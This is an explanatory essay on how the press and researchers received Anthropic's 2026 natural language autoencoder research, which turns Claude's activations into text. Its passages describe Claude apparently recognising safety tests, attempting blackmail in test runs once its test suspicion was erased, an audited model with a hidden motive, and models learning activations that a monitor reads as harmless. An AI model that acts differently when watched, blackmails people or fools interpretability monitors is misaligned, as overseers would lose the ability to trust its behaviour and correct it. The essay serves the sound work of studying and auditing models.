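Technology sites, blogs and news aggregators covered the May release within days. Articles appeared in at least English, Chinese and Japanese, along with social media posts in Italian and Turkish. Many of the writers relied on Anthropic's public post, and they were more likely to repeat its language about Claude's thoughts than its caveats.

In Japan, GIGAZINE presented the method on 8 May as translating thoughts into language, close to the title the video had a week later. Chinese outlets went further, with QbitAI writing of "mind-reading" on 8 May and Xinzhiyuan of a "mind-reading machine" on 15 May.

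PulseAugur's Chinese-language page *Anthropic的NLA技术将LLM的“想法”翻译成人类语言* ("Anthropic's NLA technology translates LLMs' 'thoughts' into human language") collects early coverage. It gives QbitAI's headline in English as "Anthropic Strikes! AI's Inner Monologue Exposed". The original subtitle is 原来Claude早就识破了人类的套路(doge), or roughly "So Claude saw through the humans' tricks long ago". The "doge" is a dog emoji that Chinese internet users add to mark a joke, but the joke only works if the reader accepts that Claude really had seen through the tests.

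### Headlines and warnings in May

English headlines differed mainly in the verb. Noqta, a Tunisian site, stayed close to Anthropic's own wording with *Anthropic Translates Claude's Thoughts Into Plain English With Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). Quantum Zeitgeist's *Anthropic’s Natural Language Autoencoders Decode Claude’s Internal Thoughts as Text* used "decode" instead of "translate", and Glitchwire's headline described Anthropic as reading "hidden thoughts". Two other outlets left the method out of the headline and led with what it seemed to reveal. RoboRhythms ran *Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time* (2026), and The Decoder ran *AI safety tests have a new problem*, which continues "Models are now faking their own reasoning traces".

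Some of the coverage was more restrained. MarkTechPost, a site that summarises AI research, announced a method that converts "internal activations" into "text explanations" and did not use the word "thoughts" in its headline. An Italian post in PulseAugur's list describes Anthropic as "provando a 'tradurre'" (trying to "translate") what happens inside models. The verb is arguably the better place for the quotation marks, since the evidence leaves the accuracy of the translation most open.

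The table compares six pages on four points.

| Outlet, date and language | Read, translated or inferred? | "Thoughts" in quotation marks? | Warns that the text can be false? | Says the explorer runs open models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glitchwire, 7 May, English | "Read" in the headline, "translates" in the article | No | Yes, says faithfulness isn't guaranteed | No mention of the explorer |
| Noqta, 7 May, English | Translated | No | Yes, says NLAs can invent details | No, mentions only the downloads for open models |
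| RoboRhythms, about 9 May, English | Translated, but "knew" in the headline | Writes of beliefs instead | Yes, with the white-jacket example | Yes |
| The Decoder, undated, English | Translated | Writes of what models "think", without quotation marks around the word | Yes, with error rates | No, mentions only the downloads for open models |
| Quantum Zeitgeist, undated, English | "Decode" in the headline, "directly reading" in the article | In the article but not the headline | Yes, briefly | Mentions it without naming the models |
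| PulseAugur, undated, Chinese | Translated | Yes | Yes, mentions hallucinations | Mentions it without naming the models |

None of the six reports presents Claude's thoughts as inferred, although Glitchwire writes that NLA readouts "suggested" that Claude recognised the blackmail scenario as a test. But all six repeat Anthropic's warning that the explanations can be wrong, even though Anthropic put its main warning near the end of its post.

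The Decoder's coverage was the most useful. It reported that explanations get general topics right about 64% of the time but specific quotations or numbers only 24% of the time. These figures, which do not appear in Anthropic's post, are rough but much more informative than saying that explanations "can be wrong". If three in four specific details are false, a striking phrase from an explanation is a poor basis for a headline.

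The press covered the explorer less well. Only RoboRhythms reported both that it existed and that it covered open models from other companies. Quantum Zeitgeist mentioned an "interactive frontend", but all the article's examples concern Claude, so readers would expect the frontend to include Claude. Glitchwire ended by saying that Anthropic had not announced whether users would ever see NLA explanations. This was true of explanations for Claude, but anyone could already read explanations for Llama and Gemma on Neuronpedia.

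The Decoder's headline is much harder to defend than its article. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer, and faking one would mean writing reasoning that did not reflect how the model reached that answer. In the blackmail test, Claude gave ethical reasons for declining and did not mention suspecting a test. In the macro case, the false statement was a variable in the program, and the trace contained nothing about a grader. Both traces may have left something out. Such omissions are a problem for safety testers who rely on traces, but nobody showed that the reasons Claude gave were invented.

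A Mastodon account called aihaberleri (Turkish for "AI news") posted much the same claim in English and Turkish. The English post describes models that "fake their reasoning processes", and the Turkish post is titled "Modeller Kendi Düşünce Süreçlerini Tahrif Ediyor" ("Models Are Falsifying Their Own Thought Processes"). The wording is close enough to The Decoder's that the account may have adapted it.

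### Reconstruction mistaken for a fact-check

Several writers who warned about false explanations also told readers that the method guards against them. According to Noqta, the NLA rebuilds the activation "to verify accuracy", and a vague or wrong explanation fails because the reconstructor can't recover the activation from it. RoboRhythms wrote that a high reconstruction score means the verbalizer "captured the real internal state". Glitchwire noted that there is no mathematical proof that the text is faithful, but still wrote that training "incentivizes accuracy".

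False text can also lead to a good reconstruction. Reporters could have found a hint of this in the paper's finding that reconstruction improved during training but the rate of false claims barely changed.

Quantum Zeitgeist quotes Anthropic's sentence that an explanation counts as good "if it leads to an accurate reconstruction", and mistakenly presents this as the answer to the problem of verifying explanations, when Anthropic had offered it as a substitute for verification. A writer summarising the post in a hurry could easily miss the difference. The resulting coverage includes both the warning and the reassurance, a few paragraphs apart, without reconciling them.

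### How the 26% became a fact about Claude

The 26% figure first appeared in the paper as a relative measure of test awareness on SWE-bench Verified, meant only for comparisons. Anthropic's post restated it as something NLAs "indicate", and other writers then reworded Anthropic's statement.

Build Fast with AI's *Anthropic Reveals Claude's Hidden Reasoning (2026)*, dated 10 May, opens with the number. The blog monkfrom.earth lists it among its key takeaways. The table shows how the number appears in five places.

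| Source | Wording | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Noqta | NLAs "flagged" awareness in 26% of "coding benchmark prompts" | One benchmark becomes coding benchmarks in general, but the NLA is still the source of the figure |
| monkfrom.earth | "Claude is aware it is being evaluated on a quarter of SWE-bench problems" | The NLA disappears from the sentence |
| RoboRhythms | "Claude Knew It Was Being Tested 26% of the Time" | Signs of awareness become knowledge, and the benchmark disappears from the headline |
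| Build Fast with AI | "up to 26% of all benchmark interactions" | One benchmark becomes all of them |
| Quantum Zeitgeist | Awareness "present 26 percent of the time" across "multiple tests" | The same, without "up to" |

Most of these writers cite or quote Anthropic's post, so they seem to have independently simplified the same sentence rather than each other's versions. Removing "NLAs indicate" makes the sentence shorter and more dramatic, but also removes the only sign that the number depends on a tool that can be wrong.

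The phrase "of the time" also misleadingly makes the figure sound like a share of Claude's working hours. A transcript counted as aware if even one of its 50 sampled explanations was flagged. Anthropic contributed to this confusion by using "16% of the time" for the destructive-coding test in its post.

The extension to all benchmarks is wrong. The Decoder reported that measured awareness exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, so it was 5% or less in the other six. Its summary omits the 26% figure and gives a better idea of how much the results varied between tests.

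Some of the comparison that the researchers wanted did survive. Noqta, RoboRhythms, monkfrom.earth and Quantum Zeitgeist all set the 26% beside the figure of under 1% for ordinary Claude.ai conversations, as Anthropic had done. But SWE-bench consists of programming problems, and a fairer comparison would be with real programming work. The paper has that figure too, 4% for Anthropic's internal Claude Code sessions. The 26% is more than 26 times the Claude.ai figure but only 6.5 times the Claude Code one:

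$$\frac{26\%}{1\%} = 26, \qquad \frac{26\%}{4\%} = 6.5$$

The second ratio is uncertain because the 4% comes from two sessions out of 50. It still suggests that part of the contrast in the press came from comparing programming tests with everyday chat. The text of Anthropic's post leaves out the 4%, and so do Noqta, RoboRhythms and Quantum Zeitgeist.

RoboRhythms drew the boldest practical conclusion, telling readers who rely on Claude's benchmark scores that those scores reflect "test-aware behavior" on at least one in four SWE-bench problems. It described Claude under test and Claude in use as observably different cognitive states. Supporting this would require evidence that Claude behaves differently on the flagged problems, for example by solving more of them, and Anthropic's post contains no such comparison. A model can recognise a familiar set of programming problems and still write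 the same code. RoboRhythms reported further down that some practitioners doubted that recognising a test would change the answer much, but it wrote its headline and advice as if that doubt had already been settled.

Quantum Zeitgeist's article got two points wrong. Anthropic had written that two Claude models seemed to believe they were being tested more often than they let on, but the article's opening paragraph said the models "appeared to underreport the frequency of safety testing". That wrongly implies the models were reporting how often they were tested. The article also said the researchers gave no success rate for NLAs in the auditing game, although the post it quotes throughout gives a rate of 12% to 15%.

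### From suspicion to motive

Some writers claimed that the blackmail test showed why Claude behaved well. Live in the Future wrote that Claude "chose the safe action partly because it knew it was being watched". RoboRhythms made the stronger claim that Claude refused because it suspected a test, not because of any safety guideline.

The May experiments can't support either version. To show that Claude declined because it was suspicious, the researchers would have had to remove the suspicion and see whether Claude still declined. Noqta correctly made only a conditional claim, that if a model knows it is being tested, its good behaviour in the test is weaker evidence that it will behave well elsewhere.

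Two months later, Anthropic published a roughly similar experiment, using a different tool, in its research on Claude's internal workspace. The Next Web's *Anthropic built a tool that reads Claude’s unspoken thoughts* reports that the researchers put Claude in a similar blackmail scenario and then erased the internal signs that it recognised a test. Blackmail attempts rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The share of runs in which Claude openly said the situation was clearly a test fell from 71% to 3%.

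So the writers who suspected a causal link in May were at least partly right, though they had no evidence for it at the time. If the second condition also had 180 runs, Claude attempted blackmail in about 7% of them and refrained in the rest, even with most of its suspicion gone. Suspicion therefore seems to have made a difference in a minority of runs, which fits "partly" far better than it fits RoboRhythms' claim that suspicion was the whole reason.

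Build Fast with AI added to the confusion by covering two Anthropic papers in one article, under a heading about the company revealing Claude's hidden reasoning and eliminating blackmail. Only the part about hidden reasoning concerns NLAs, which describe activations and don't train Claude to behave differently. monkfrom.earth also covered both subjects and reported that training on documents about Claude's principles had cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

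### Articles written by machines

Language models wrote some of the coverage, and several sites disclosed this. Machine Herald's *Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders Turn Claude's Internal Activations Into Readable Text* (2026), dated 22 May, lists its author as Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model that had acted as the auditor in Anthropic's auditing game. gentic.news' *Anthropic Trains Claude to Translate Its Own Activations Into Text* is labeled "AI-Generated". PulseAugur credits its summary to Google's Gemini. Glitchwire's byline is "AI Desk", which could mean that the desk covers AI or that an AI wrote the article.

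The openly machine-written pages had some of the calmer headlines. Machine Herald and gentic.news both refer to activations, and PulseAugur puts "thoughts" in quotation marks. But PulseAugur describes its summary as based on 27 sources, and judging by their titles and opening lines, only 12 of them are about NLAs. Eight concern "Dreaming", an unrelated Anthropic feature that lets AI agents review their past sessions and reorganise their memory. Anthropic released it in the same week as NLAs, and the software that groups the news apparently failed to separate the two. Other sources are about online scammers and the open-source program curl.

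Other pages carry no such notice and contain quotations that look invented. *Anthropic Unveils Breakthrough Tool That Lets Anyone Read AI's Inner Thoughts* appeared on the site Casinolinks. It quotes a "Dr. Emily Zhang" and a "Dr. Michael Torres", supposedly an interpretability researcher and an engineer at Anthropic. Torres compares the method to catching a cheating student "by reading their inner monologue". Copies ran on Baijing, Betsports and Whatschat. The Whatschat page is stamped late on 8 May.

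The paper by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues lists twenty authors, and neither name is among them. It does list a Zhang, but that is Yang Zhang. The two speakers may still exist, since many Anthropic employees did not work on the paper.

A sister article makes invention the more likely explanation. *Anthropic Unveils Breakthrough AI Translation Tool* attributes its quotations to an unfilled placeholder, "Dr. [Name], lead researcher at Anthropic", which appears three times. The quotations were evidently written before there was anyone to attribute them to. This text also ran on at least four sites, including Putty-p, Emeditor and Whatschat, where it is timestamped about four hours after the Zhang version.

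Both articles credit their images to MarkTechPost, and some of the wording seems to come from there as well. MarkTechPost's article opens by saying that activations are, in effect, where the model's thinking happens. The first remark attributed to Zhang, a scientist, is "Activations are where the model's thinking happens", which was apparently written by MarkTechPost's journalist.

The rewrites also differ on what Anthropic did. The Zhang and "[Name]" versions both announce three real applications of NLAs before the public release, and both correctly describe the first, in which Claude Mythos Preview broke a rule against macros. For the other two, the Zhang version lists models that are "confident but silent" and hidden biases in reasoning, while the "[Name]" version lists hidden biases and general debugging. A third rewrite, Whatschat's *7 Surprising Ways Anthropic's Natural Language Autoencoders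 Reveal Claude's Hidden Thoughts*, claims that Anthropic used NLAs to make fine-tuning more efficient. None of these matches the other examples in Anthropic's post, which are the replies in the wrong language and the unspoken suspicion of tests. The program doing the rewriting may have received only the beginning of an article that promised three examples, and then made up the rest.

The Zhang headline's claim that Anthropic let "anyone" read Claude's activations is also false, because Anthropic kept the NLAs for Claude to itself. The "[Name]" version repeats the claim and adds that the round trip ensures the explanation is accurate. It does not warn that the text can be false, and the only caveat in the Zhang version is an unnamed expert's remark that the tool is "not perfect".

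It is hard to know how many people read this coverage. The gentic.news page showed 11 views after seven hours. Search engines and other programs that gather articles to write their own summaries may make more use of the copies than human readers do.

### July 2026: from hidden thoughts to consciousness

On 6 July Anthropic published research on a workspace inside Claude, which it calls the J-space after the Jacobian, a mathematical tool the researchers used to find it. According to Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), the J-space is a small collection of internal patterns, each linked to a single word. Claude can report what is in it, change its contents on request and use them in silent reasoning. Axios describes a test in which Anthropic told Claude to think about the Golden Gate Bridge while copying an unrelated sentence, and "bridge" and "California" appeared in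 the J-space. The J-space holds at most a few dozen concepts and accounts for less than a tenth of Claude's internal activity.

This research reached a wider press than NLAs had, including general newspapers, and journalists again wrote about reading thoughts. Martindale's (2026) headline in Tom's Hardware, *Anthropic says it can read Claude's 'thoughts'*, attributed the claim to Anthropic and put "thoughts" in quotation marks. Tahir's (2026) headline in Pakistan's The News International, *Anthropic study reveals the hidden 'mind' of Claude AI*, did the same with "mind", but the article described what happens "when the Claude AI thinks" without putting quotation marks around "thinks".

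Other headlines gave Claude a more active role. Axios described Claude as carving out "its own space to ponder". The Tom's Guide headline opened with a quotation from Anthropic's video, *'We can find what Claude is thinking, but not telling us'*, and added that the AI "has created its own brain space". Anthropic claimed that nobody designed the J-space and that it emerged during training. A training process can produce a useful structure without the model setting out to build one.

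The May headlines were about what Claude might be hiding, and none of those quoted above mentions consciousness. In July, consciousness was hard to avoid because Anthropic had brought it up. The idea of a global workspace comes from a theory of human consciousness, and Axios counted more than 200 uses of the word "conscious" in the paper.

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) makes a narrower claim than that count suggests. It uses the term "access consciousness", which philosophers and neuroscientists apply to information that a mind can put into words, reason with and act on. The researchers take no position on the separate question of whether having such information feels like anything, which is usually called phenomenal consciousness.

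Outlets handled this distinction differently. In Russian, Darth Sahara (2026), in *Внутри Claude обнаружили скрытое пространство для рассуждений* ("A hidden space for reasoning found inside Claude"), added in the second half of the headline that this is not proof of AI consciousness. In Chinese, TMTPost left the question open with the headline *Claude有了“没说出口的念头”，AI意识还远吗？* ("Claude has 'unspoken thoughts': is AI consciousness still far off?"). Later in the month, Taiwan's TechNews reported on an interview Jack Lindsey had given to the Japanese newspaper Nikkei, and asked in its headline whether AI can "reflect". Lindsey gave more practical reasons for the research, saying that it has scientific value and helps people judge whether an AI is doing something malicious.

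The Brazilian site Canaltech focused on vocabulary in *Claude "pensa sozinho"?* ("Does Claude 'think on its own'?"), where Salvatico (2026) reported that specialists were arguing about Anthropic's use of human terms such as "thinking" and "in its head". At the same time, an old remark had resurfaced in which Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, worried that Claude might become anxious when people are mean to it online. Gustavo Torrente, who teaches at the Brazilian college FIAP, called the research interesting but objected to words like anxiety, consciousness and thoughts.

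The Next Web was among the more careful outlets, despite a headline in which the tool "caught the model scheming". It explained that the lens can only name concepts that fit into a single word, so a plan involving, say, "prompt injection" may show up in pieces or not at all. It also quoted Tom McGrath, chief scientist of the interpretability company Goodfire, who compared the lens to "a flashlight rather than an overhead lamp". But like much of the May coverage, it mentioned a public demo on Neuronpedia and did not say which model the demo used.

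By August, the paper's careful wording had had only a limited effect on how people understood it. Bergmann (2026) observed in *What Anthropic's J-space research means for the future of AI*, an article for IBM, that both favourable and hostile responses had often taken Anthropic to be claiming that its models are conscious in the way people are.

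## What researchers and technical readers said in May 2026

Four coauthors posted the paper's abstract on the Alignment Forum, a site where AI safety researchers discuss technical work, on the day of the release. Anthropic's public post reached a wider technical audience through Hacker News, where it had 316 points and 100 comments after 20 hours. Most people there write under pseudonyms. Few commenters claimed to work on interpretability, but the commenters raised most of the objections that researchers later tested.

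Many technical readers were pleased that they could download the code and weights. In the Hacker News thread, zozbot234 listed the open models that the release covered and called it "huge news". Another user, rvz, replied that it didn't count, because Anthropic would never release the weights of a Claude model. zozbot234 answered that the NLAs are themselves open models, whichever model they read. rvz may well be right about Claude, but without the released code and weights, outsiders could have done little more than argue about Anthropic's examples.

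Others welcomed how easy the output is to read. In the essay *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, Dubach (2026) calls NLAs the first interpretability tool whose output "you can read on the train". Few people can read an attribution graph, but any safety reviewer can read a paragraph, so many more people could take part in an audit. But reviewers may not notice when a fluent paragraph is false, whereas they know when they can't follow an attribution graph. Dubach shares this worry and advises watching whether "readable" comes to mean plausible more often than true.

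Readers were often both enthusiastic and doubtful. On Hacker News, rao-v wrote that natural language autoencoders were the first approach to activations that looked like a plausible path to understanding models, then asked how anyone could tell whether the plausible text reflected what the model was "thinking".

### An MRI scan with captions

In *An MRI For LLMs*, Petkov, a security specialist who builds AI software, describes the NLA as a trained translator and rejects the idea that it reads minds. Petkov compares it to an MRI scanner that adds captions to its images. The captions can be wrong, so a reader should treat them as evidence and not as a confession by Claude.

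The comparison correctly places the errors in the caption, since software can copy an activation out of a model exactly and the scan is therefore reliable. But a radiologist who doubts a report can look at the scan again, while the scan here is a list of thousands of numbers that nobody can read, so most readers depend on the caption. Petkov also writes that if the reconstruction works, the explanation "probably captured something real". That is fair for the explanation as a whole, but it doesn't identify which part is real.

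Wanjiko (2026), in *We Can Now Read What Claude Is Thinking. Kind Of*, adds that Anthropic was studying its own model, so its claims deserve the usual scrutiny of self-reported progress. Wanjiko also points out that about 85% of audits in the auditing game failed even with an NLA, but goes too far in saying that the misaligned model went "undetected" in those cases. An audit could find the model's odd habits and still count as a failure if it missed the motive behind them. Wanjiko also writes that Claude "knew it was being tested" in the blackmail test, which is a more confident claim than the "Kind Of" in the title suggests.

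### Where the voice comes from

Dubach argues that, because of the warm start and the KL penalty, part of every explanation reflects how Claude Opus 4.5 portrays a model thinking aloud. If so, the text's form would be much the same whatever the activation contained, and so would not be evidence about the target model.

One exchange in the Hacker News thread shows why this matters. A user called optimalsolver was surprised that Claude has the concepts of "I" and "me" in its non-verbal reasoning. That doesn't follow from the explanations, because the verbalizer chose those words. It could have conveyed much the same information with "the assistant suspects a test", and nobody would have taken that for inner speech. (The replies to optimalsolver were mostly jokes about souls and demons.)

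Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concede that the warm start introduces biases they can't identify. They could reply that the verbalizer can copy the form of Opus 4.5's writing without copying its content. Opus 4.5 taught the verbalizer to write short paragraphs about a text's genre and its next words, but didn't teach it to mention Russian in the transcript where Claude was about to answer in Russian and Korean in the one where Claude was about to answer in Korean.

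rao-v had a thought experiment against this kind of reply. Suppose someone repeated the training but required the verbalizer to subtly promote obscure sodas from the 1980s. rao-v expected that reconstruction would hardly suffer, so a good score could not show whether the general drift of an explanation came from the target model or from the people who trained the verbalizer. Another user, mike_hearn, asked where such a bias would come from in practice. rao-v answered that it would come from the models' sense of which stories humans like to see.

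*How robust are natural language autoencoders* later tried something similar, with a love of ancient Carthage in place of soda, and reinforcement learning removed nearly all of the bias. The result supports Anthropic's position on biases unrelated to the activation, since useless words take up room, but it is less reassuring about biases that vary with the activation. A verbalizer that wrote "the model suspects a test" whenever the text looked like a test would give the reconstructor useful information about the text, so training could reward the habit even if the model suspected nothing.

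Developers could change the format. *Some observations about NLA explanations*, also on LessWrong, suggests using the limited number of tokens to cover more features, with a shorter description of each.

### A good match and a false sentence

On Hacker News, visarga called the method beautiful because an autoencoder must represent everything and hide nothing to recover the original. sobellian replied that the autoencoder could invent a secret language inside ordinary English. lern_too_spel added that text with the exact opposite of an activation's meaning would achieve an equally low loss, as long as the reconstructor could reverse it.

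In the best reply in the thread, NiloCK argued that the verbalizer never sees the text the target model was reading, so if it writes a thought that is on topic and makes sense in that context, it would be quite a coincidence if the meaning were unrelated to the activation. rao-v agreed. This is a good argument against a private code, and it fits with the paper's finding that paraphrasing the explanations did little damage. But it only supports trusting an explanation about the general subject of the text. An explanation can be on topic and still name the wrong king, and jsmith45 noted that the two halves might learn to swap two related concepts if nothing in the training data required them to distinguish the two.

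A harsher critic, x312, argued that the activation and the explanation might share only something broad, such as "this is an adversarial scenario". Reconstruction would then look good even though the explanation did not identify the cause of the model's answer. x312 also accused Anthropic of knowingly overclaiming. zozbot234 pointed to the rabbit couplet, where changing the explanation changed the rhyme. That result answers x312's objection for the rhyme, and the odd-number experiment answers it for the reward. Neither result answers it for other readings, such as the suspicion in the blackmail test, where the researchers reported no such edit.

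azakai proposed a check that doesn't depend on the distance between vectors: put the reconstructed activation back into the model, let it continue, and see whether it behaves as before. If it does, the text has preserved what the model uses, whatever the numerical error. The closest experiment in the paper is the direct replacement with an edited reconstruction, which changed the rhyme on Haiku 3.5 and had no effect on Opus 4.6.

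Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that a good reconstruction doesn't show that any single sentence of an explanation is correct, which is why they advise reading for themes. Later work strengthens the objection. *NLA explanations can be shortened without harming* describes cutting explanations by 28% with almost no change in reconstruction, so much of the usual text may contribute nothing to the score.

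### Whose knowledge is it?

On Hacker News, the user phire repeated the paper's warning that the verbalizer, as a full language model, can make inferences that aren't in the activation, but still called NLAs a useful approximation for auditing.

Researchers had evidence of this problem before Anthropic published. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues examined two earlier methods that use a language model to read activations. LIT trains a model to answer questions about activations, while Patchscopes inserts an activation into a model with no extra training. The questions were simple, such as which currency a country uses. As a baseline, the researchers gave the same model the original text and the question, without the activation. The table shows the average share of correct answers across six kinds of question.

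| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B |
|---|---|---|
| LIT | 64% | 61% |
| Patchscopes | 38% | 27% |
| Text only, no activation | 64% | 68% |

Neither method beat the baseline, so a high score on these questions is not evidence that a verbalizer has extracted information from the target model. Li and colleagues then designed a task where the verbalizer and the target had different information. When the verbalizer had information that the target lacked, it often used that information to answer.

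They did not test NLAs, which read only one activation at a time and are given no question that could contain clues. Reading a single activation may offer less protection than it seems. Li and colleagues trained a model to recover the input text from one activation, and answering from the imperfect recovered text worked about as well as Patchscopes on three of six kinds of question.

The five tests that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used to show that explanations grow more informative can't settle the matter either, because a language model given the full input would probably score well on all of them. The researchers acknowledge this and use the tests only to compare NLAs with one another. In July, *Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* cited a LessWrong experiment in which descriptions by a model that never saw the activation produced about equally good reconstructions.

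A better reply comes from cases where the text alone would not have suggested the answer. An open-model NLA placed the opening of the Russian case on American Reddit, which suggests that "Russian" was not an obvious guess from the words. But Claude's verbalizer is a copy of Claude, so it may share the faulty association that made Claude answer in Russian, and it could have made the same mistaken inference by itself. An auditor would have found the bad training data either way. Someone who wants to know what the target model was representing at that token would need to know whether the verbalizer read "Russian" from the activation or inferred it from the text.

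comex raised a related question on Hacker News, asking whether a verbalizer gains any real insight from having the same architecture as its target, and saw no test in the paper with a different one. Such a test would help here, because a verbalizer built from another company's model would be less likely to share Claude's peculiar associations.

### One layer at a time

sva_ found it odd that an NLA reads a single layer, since a later layer might "think" something different about the same input. The auditing game gives the objection its force: the NLA at the usual depth found the model's habits and missed the motive behind them.

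Another user, Destructotor, pointed to a result in the paper's appendix. When the researchers gave the NLA trained at the later layer activations from earlier layers, it did mention reward models, and more often than the NLA trained at the middle of the model. The researchers suspect that activations from an unfamiliar layer make a verbalizer produce text that is more striking but less coherent.

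This result could count in favour of NLAs. The verbalizer was the same and only the activations changed, so the later activations probably did not contain the idea in a form it could decode. But a verbalizer given unfamiliar input may also rely more on what it learned in training, and this one began as a copy of a model trained on the invented Oxford study. That makes the higher rate a little suspicious, since one would expect the NLA trained on the middle layer to decode that layer best.

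Several commenters wanted NLAs at a series of layers, so that a reader could follow an idea as it develops. According to Destructotor, Anthropic's researchers also mention training one NLA to accept activations from several layers. Training a separate NLA for each layer would take a lot of compute. Joint training took 576 processor-hours for Gemma 3 27B, so covering ten layers at that rate would take 5,760.

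### Training a model to look harmless

Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. If a developer rewarded a model whenever the NLA's explanations of its activations looked harmless, the model could become harmless, or it could learn activations that the verbalizer describes as harmless without changing its behaviour. Both outcomes would earn the same reward, and an auditor who later read the explanations could not tell which had occurred.

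astrange raised this on Hacker News as a reason why no lasting path to understanding models exists. skybrian replied that Goodhart's law "isn't magic". Anthropic freezes the target model while it trains the NLA, so the target learns nothing from what the verbalizer writes, and the two copies have no incentive to protect it. Elsewhere in the thread, astrange accepted that the problem shouldn't arise unless someone uses the NLA as a reward, but added that it could still arise eventually if people use it to make any decision.

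If a company reads the explanations before a release, rejects a version with worrying ones, changes the training and tries again, it is also selecting for explanations that look good. This pressure is much weaker than a direct reward because it acts through a few decisions rather than millions of training steps. But audits exist to inform decisions, so no company can avoid it completely.

NiloCK worried that future models would find the NLA research in their training data and learn to defend against it. skybrian answered that a model has no motive to cheat unless cheating earns a higher score. Learning about the method also wouldn't necessarily let a model control its activations, though Anthropic's research in July suggested that Claude has some control over a small part of them.

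The danger lies in rewarding the target model for how its activations read. Rewarding the verbalizer for accuracy, as Bazzani and Mossing did in November, does not train the target. NLAs are expensive to run, which gives some protection for now, but a developer could reduce the expense by sampling a few tokens from each transcript. Dubach predicts that within a year someone will publish a paper that uses readable activations as a reward, and that it won't mention what the method loses.

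### Did Anthropic leave these problems out?

Dubach criticizes Anthropic's announcement for skipping "three structural problems": the inherited voice, the narrow basis of the auditing figure, and the dependence on a frozen target. In the essay, Dubach also discusses cost, layers and false statements. The table compares all six points with the post and the paper.

| Dubach's point | Anthropic's post | The paper |
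|---|---|---|
| The voice comes from the warm start | Does not mention the warm start | Prints the prompt and says the style persists |
| The auditing figure depends on withholding the training data | States that condition, but not how well plain search works | Reports the other conditions too |
| The method is honest only while the target is frozen | Calls the target frozen, but does not discuss rewarding a model for its explanations | Freezes the target, and considers NLAs too expensive for every token of a training run |
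| NLAs are expensive | Says so, without figures | Gives hardware and training times |
| The layer matters | Does not mention it | Reports that the later layer missed the motive |
| Explanations can be false | Calls this the most important limitation | Measures it |

Dubach is right about the voice. The post quotes first-person phrases from the explanations but leaves out that another Claude model had taught the verbalizer what such a text should look like, which is probably the most serious omission. The criticism about the frozen target is also fair, although it concerns a possible future use, not the experiments Anthropic was announcing.

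Dubach's charge about the auditing game is weaker. Dubach writes that the press release "leads with" a four- to fivefold improvement, but the post contains no such multiple and gives the figures near the end. Dubach apparently divided 12% and 15% by 3%, a rate that auditors without NLAs did not reach. The essay also claims that NLAs give an advantage only when auditors lack the training data, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs also helped auditors who had all of it. Dubach grants that auditors of real models generally can't search the training data, which makes the post's comparison more relevant.

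Anthropic spends a paragraph of the post on the cost of NLAs, and says they are impractical for reading every token of a long transcript or for large-scale monitoring during training. Dubach is therefore wrong to suggest that the post plays down the cost.

The essay is more useful to buyers of AI systems than to critics of the announcement. Dubach advises buyers to ask a vendor which layer its NLA reads, what data it was trained on, and whether the auditors ran it at the points where behavioural tests had found something odd. Dubach also advises them to ask whether the explanations have ever been used in a training reward, which is the question Dubach expects vendors to evade.

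## What later studies found about the accuracy of the text

Between June and November 2026, researchers tested many of the objections readers had raised in May. Most used the NLAs that Anthropic had released for open-weight models or trained their own on similar models, so the error rates they found don't apply directly to the NLAs Anthropic uses on Claude.

In *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, a draft dated 22 October, Kevin Denamganaï asks whether an explanation helps someone tell a true account of an activation from a false one. Auditors need explanations that do this, but NLA training doesn't reward it.

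### A line-up of true and false accounts

Denamganaï took 40 chatbot conversations, recorded one activation near the end of each as Qwen 2.5 7B read it, and used the released verbalizer to explain that activation. The study treated this explanation as the true account and compared it with up to eight false ones. The reconstructor turned each account into a vector, and accounts scored higher the closer their vectors were to the real activation. This test should favor the NLA, because the reconstructor was trained alongside the verbalizer and a human reader has no real activation to compare with.

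For one conversation, the explanation contained nine claims, including that the user was asking about trademark compliance. Another model wrote an alternative version by changing only "trademark" to "copyright". The two are legally different, but the change hardly affected the reconstructor's score.

The true account won all 320 comparisons against false accounts that were explanations of other conversations. Against false accounts with one changed claim, it won 60% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 47% to 73%, so the result is compatible with guessing. The win rate stayed between 56% and 64% whether the false accounts had one, two or four changed claims.

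The loss would lead one to expect this, because it never compares two accounts of the same activation. Two texts that differ by a word produce almost the same vector. The reconstructor already misses the real activation by about 22 degrees, and a one-word edit moves its answer by only 1.6 degrees, in a direction nearly perpendicular to the existing error. By Pythagoras, the new error is roughly

$$\sqrt{22^2 + 1.6^2} \approx 22.06 \text{ degrees}$$

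A false claim of this kind therefore worsens the score by about 0.06 degrees. Describing the wrong conversation worsens it by about 24 degrees, so training strongly rewards getting the conversation right and gives almost no reward for getting "trademark" right. Light paraphrases that kept every claim true worsened the score by 1.78 degrees on average, more than a false claim of this kind does when the original wording is otherwise kept.

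Denamganaï had expected the rivals to be harder to reject than random word swaps, but they were easier. The random swaps, which changed a word without deliberately changing a claim, came out at 48% to 51%. The reconstructor may therefore be slightly sensitive to meaning, though the confidence intervals overlap.

The study covers one NLA, and only 35 conversations had usable one-claim rivals. I think a bigger weakness is that it assumes the verbalizer's own explanation is true. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) checked the claims of the released Qwen NLA and found that 93% had no support in the text or contradicted it. If the user never mentioned trademarks, the comparison with "copyright" is between two false claims, and no judge could reliably do better than chance. The 60% figure therefore depends on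 this assumption, though Denamganaï's argument about the loss does not. A cleaner test would start from explanations that someone had already checked.

### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld argue for a related conclusion without new experiments. They divide explanations into clauses that identify an activation and clauses that characterise it. Their invented example is an explanation that a state fires on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The words about apology may be enough for the reconstructor to rebuild the activation. Deleting the clause about softening bad news, or replacing it with a claim that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only as far as the edit moved the reconstructed vector.

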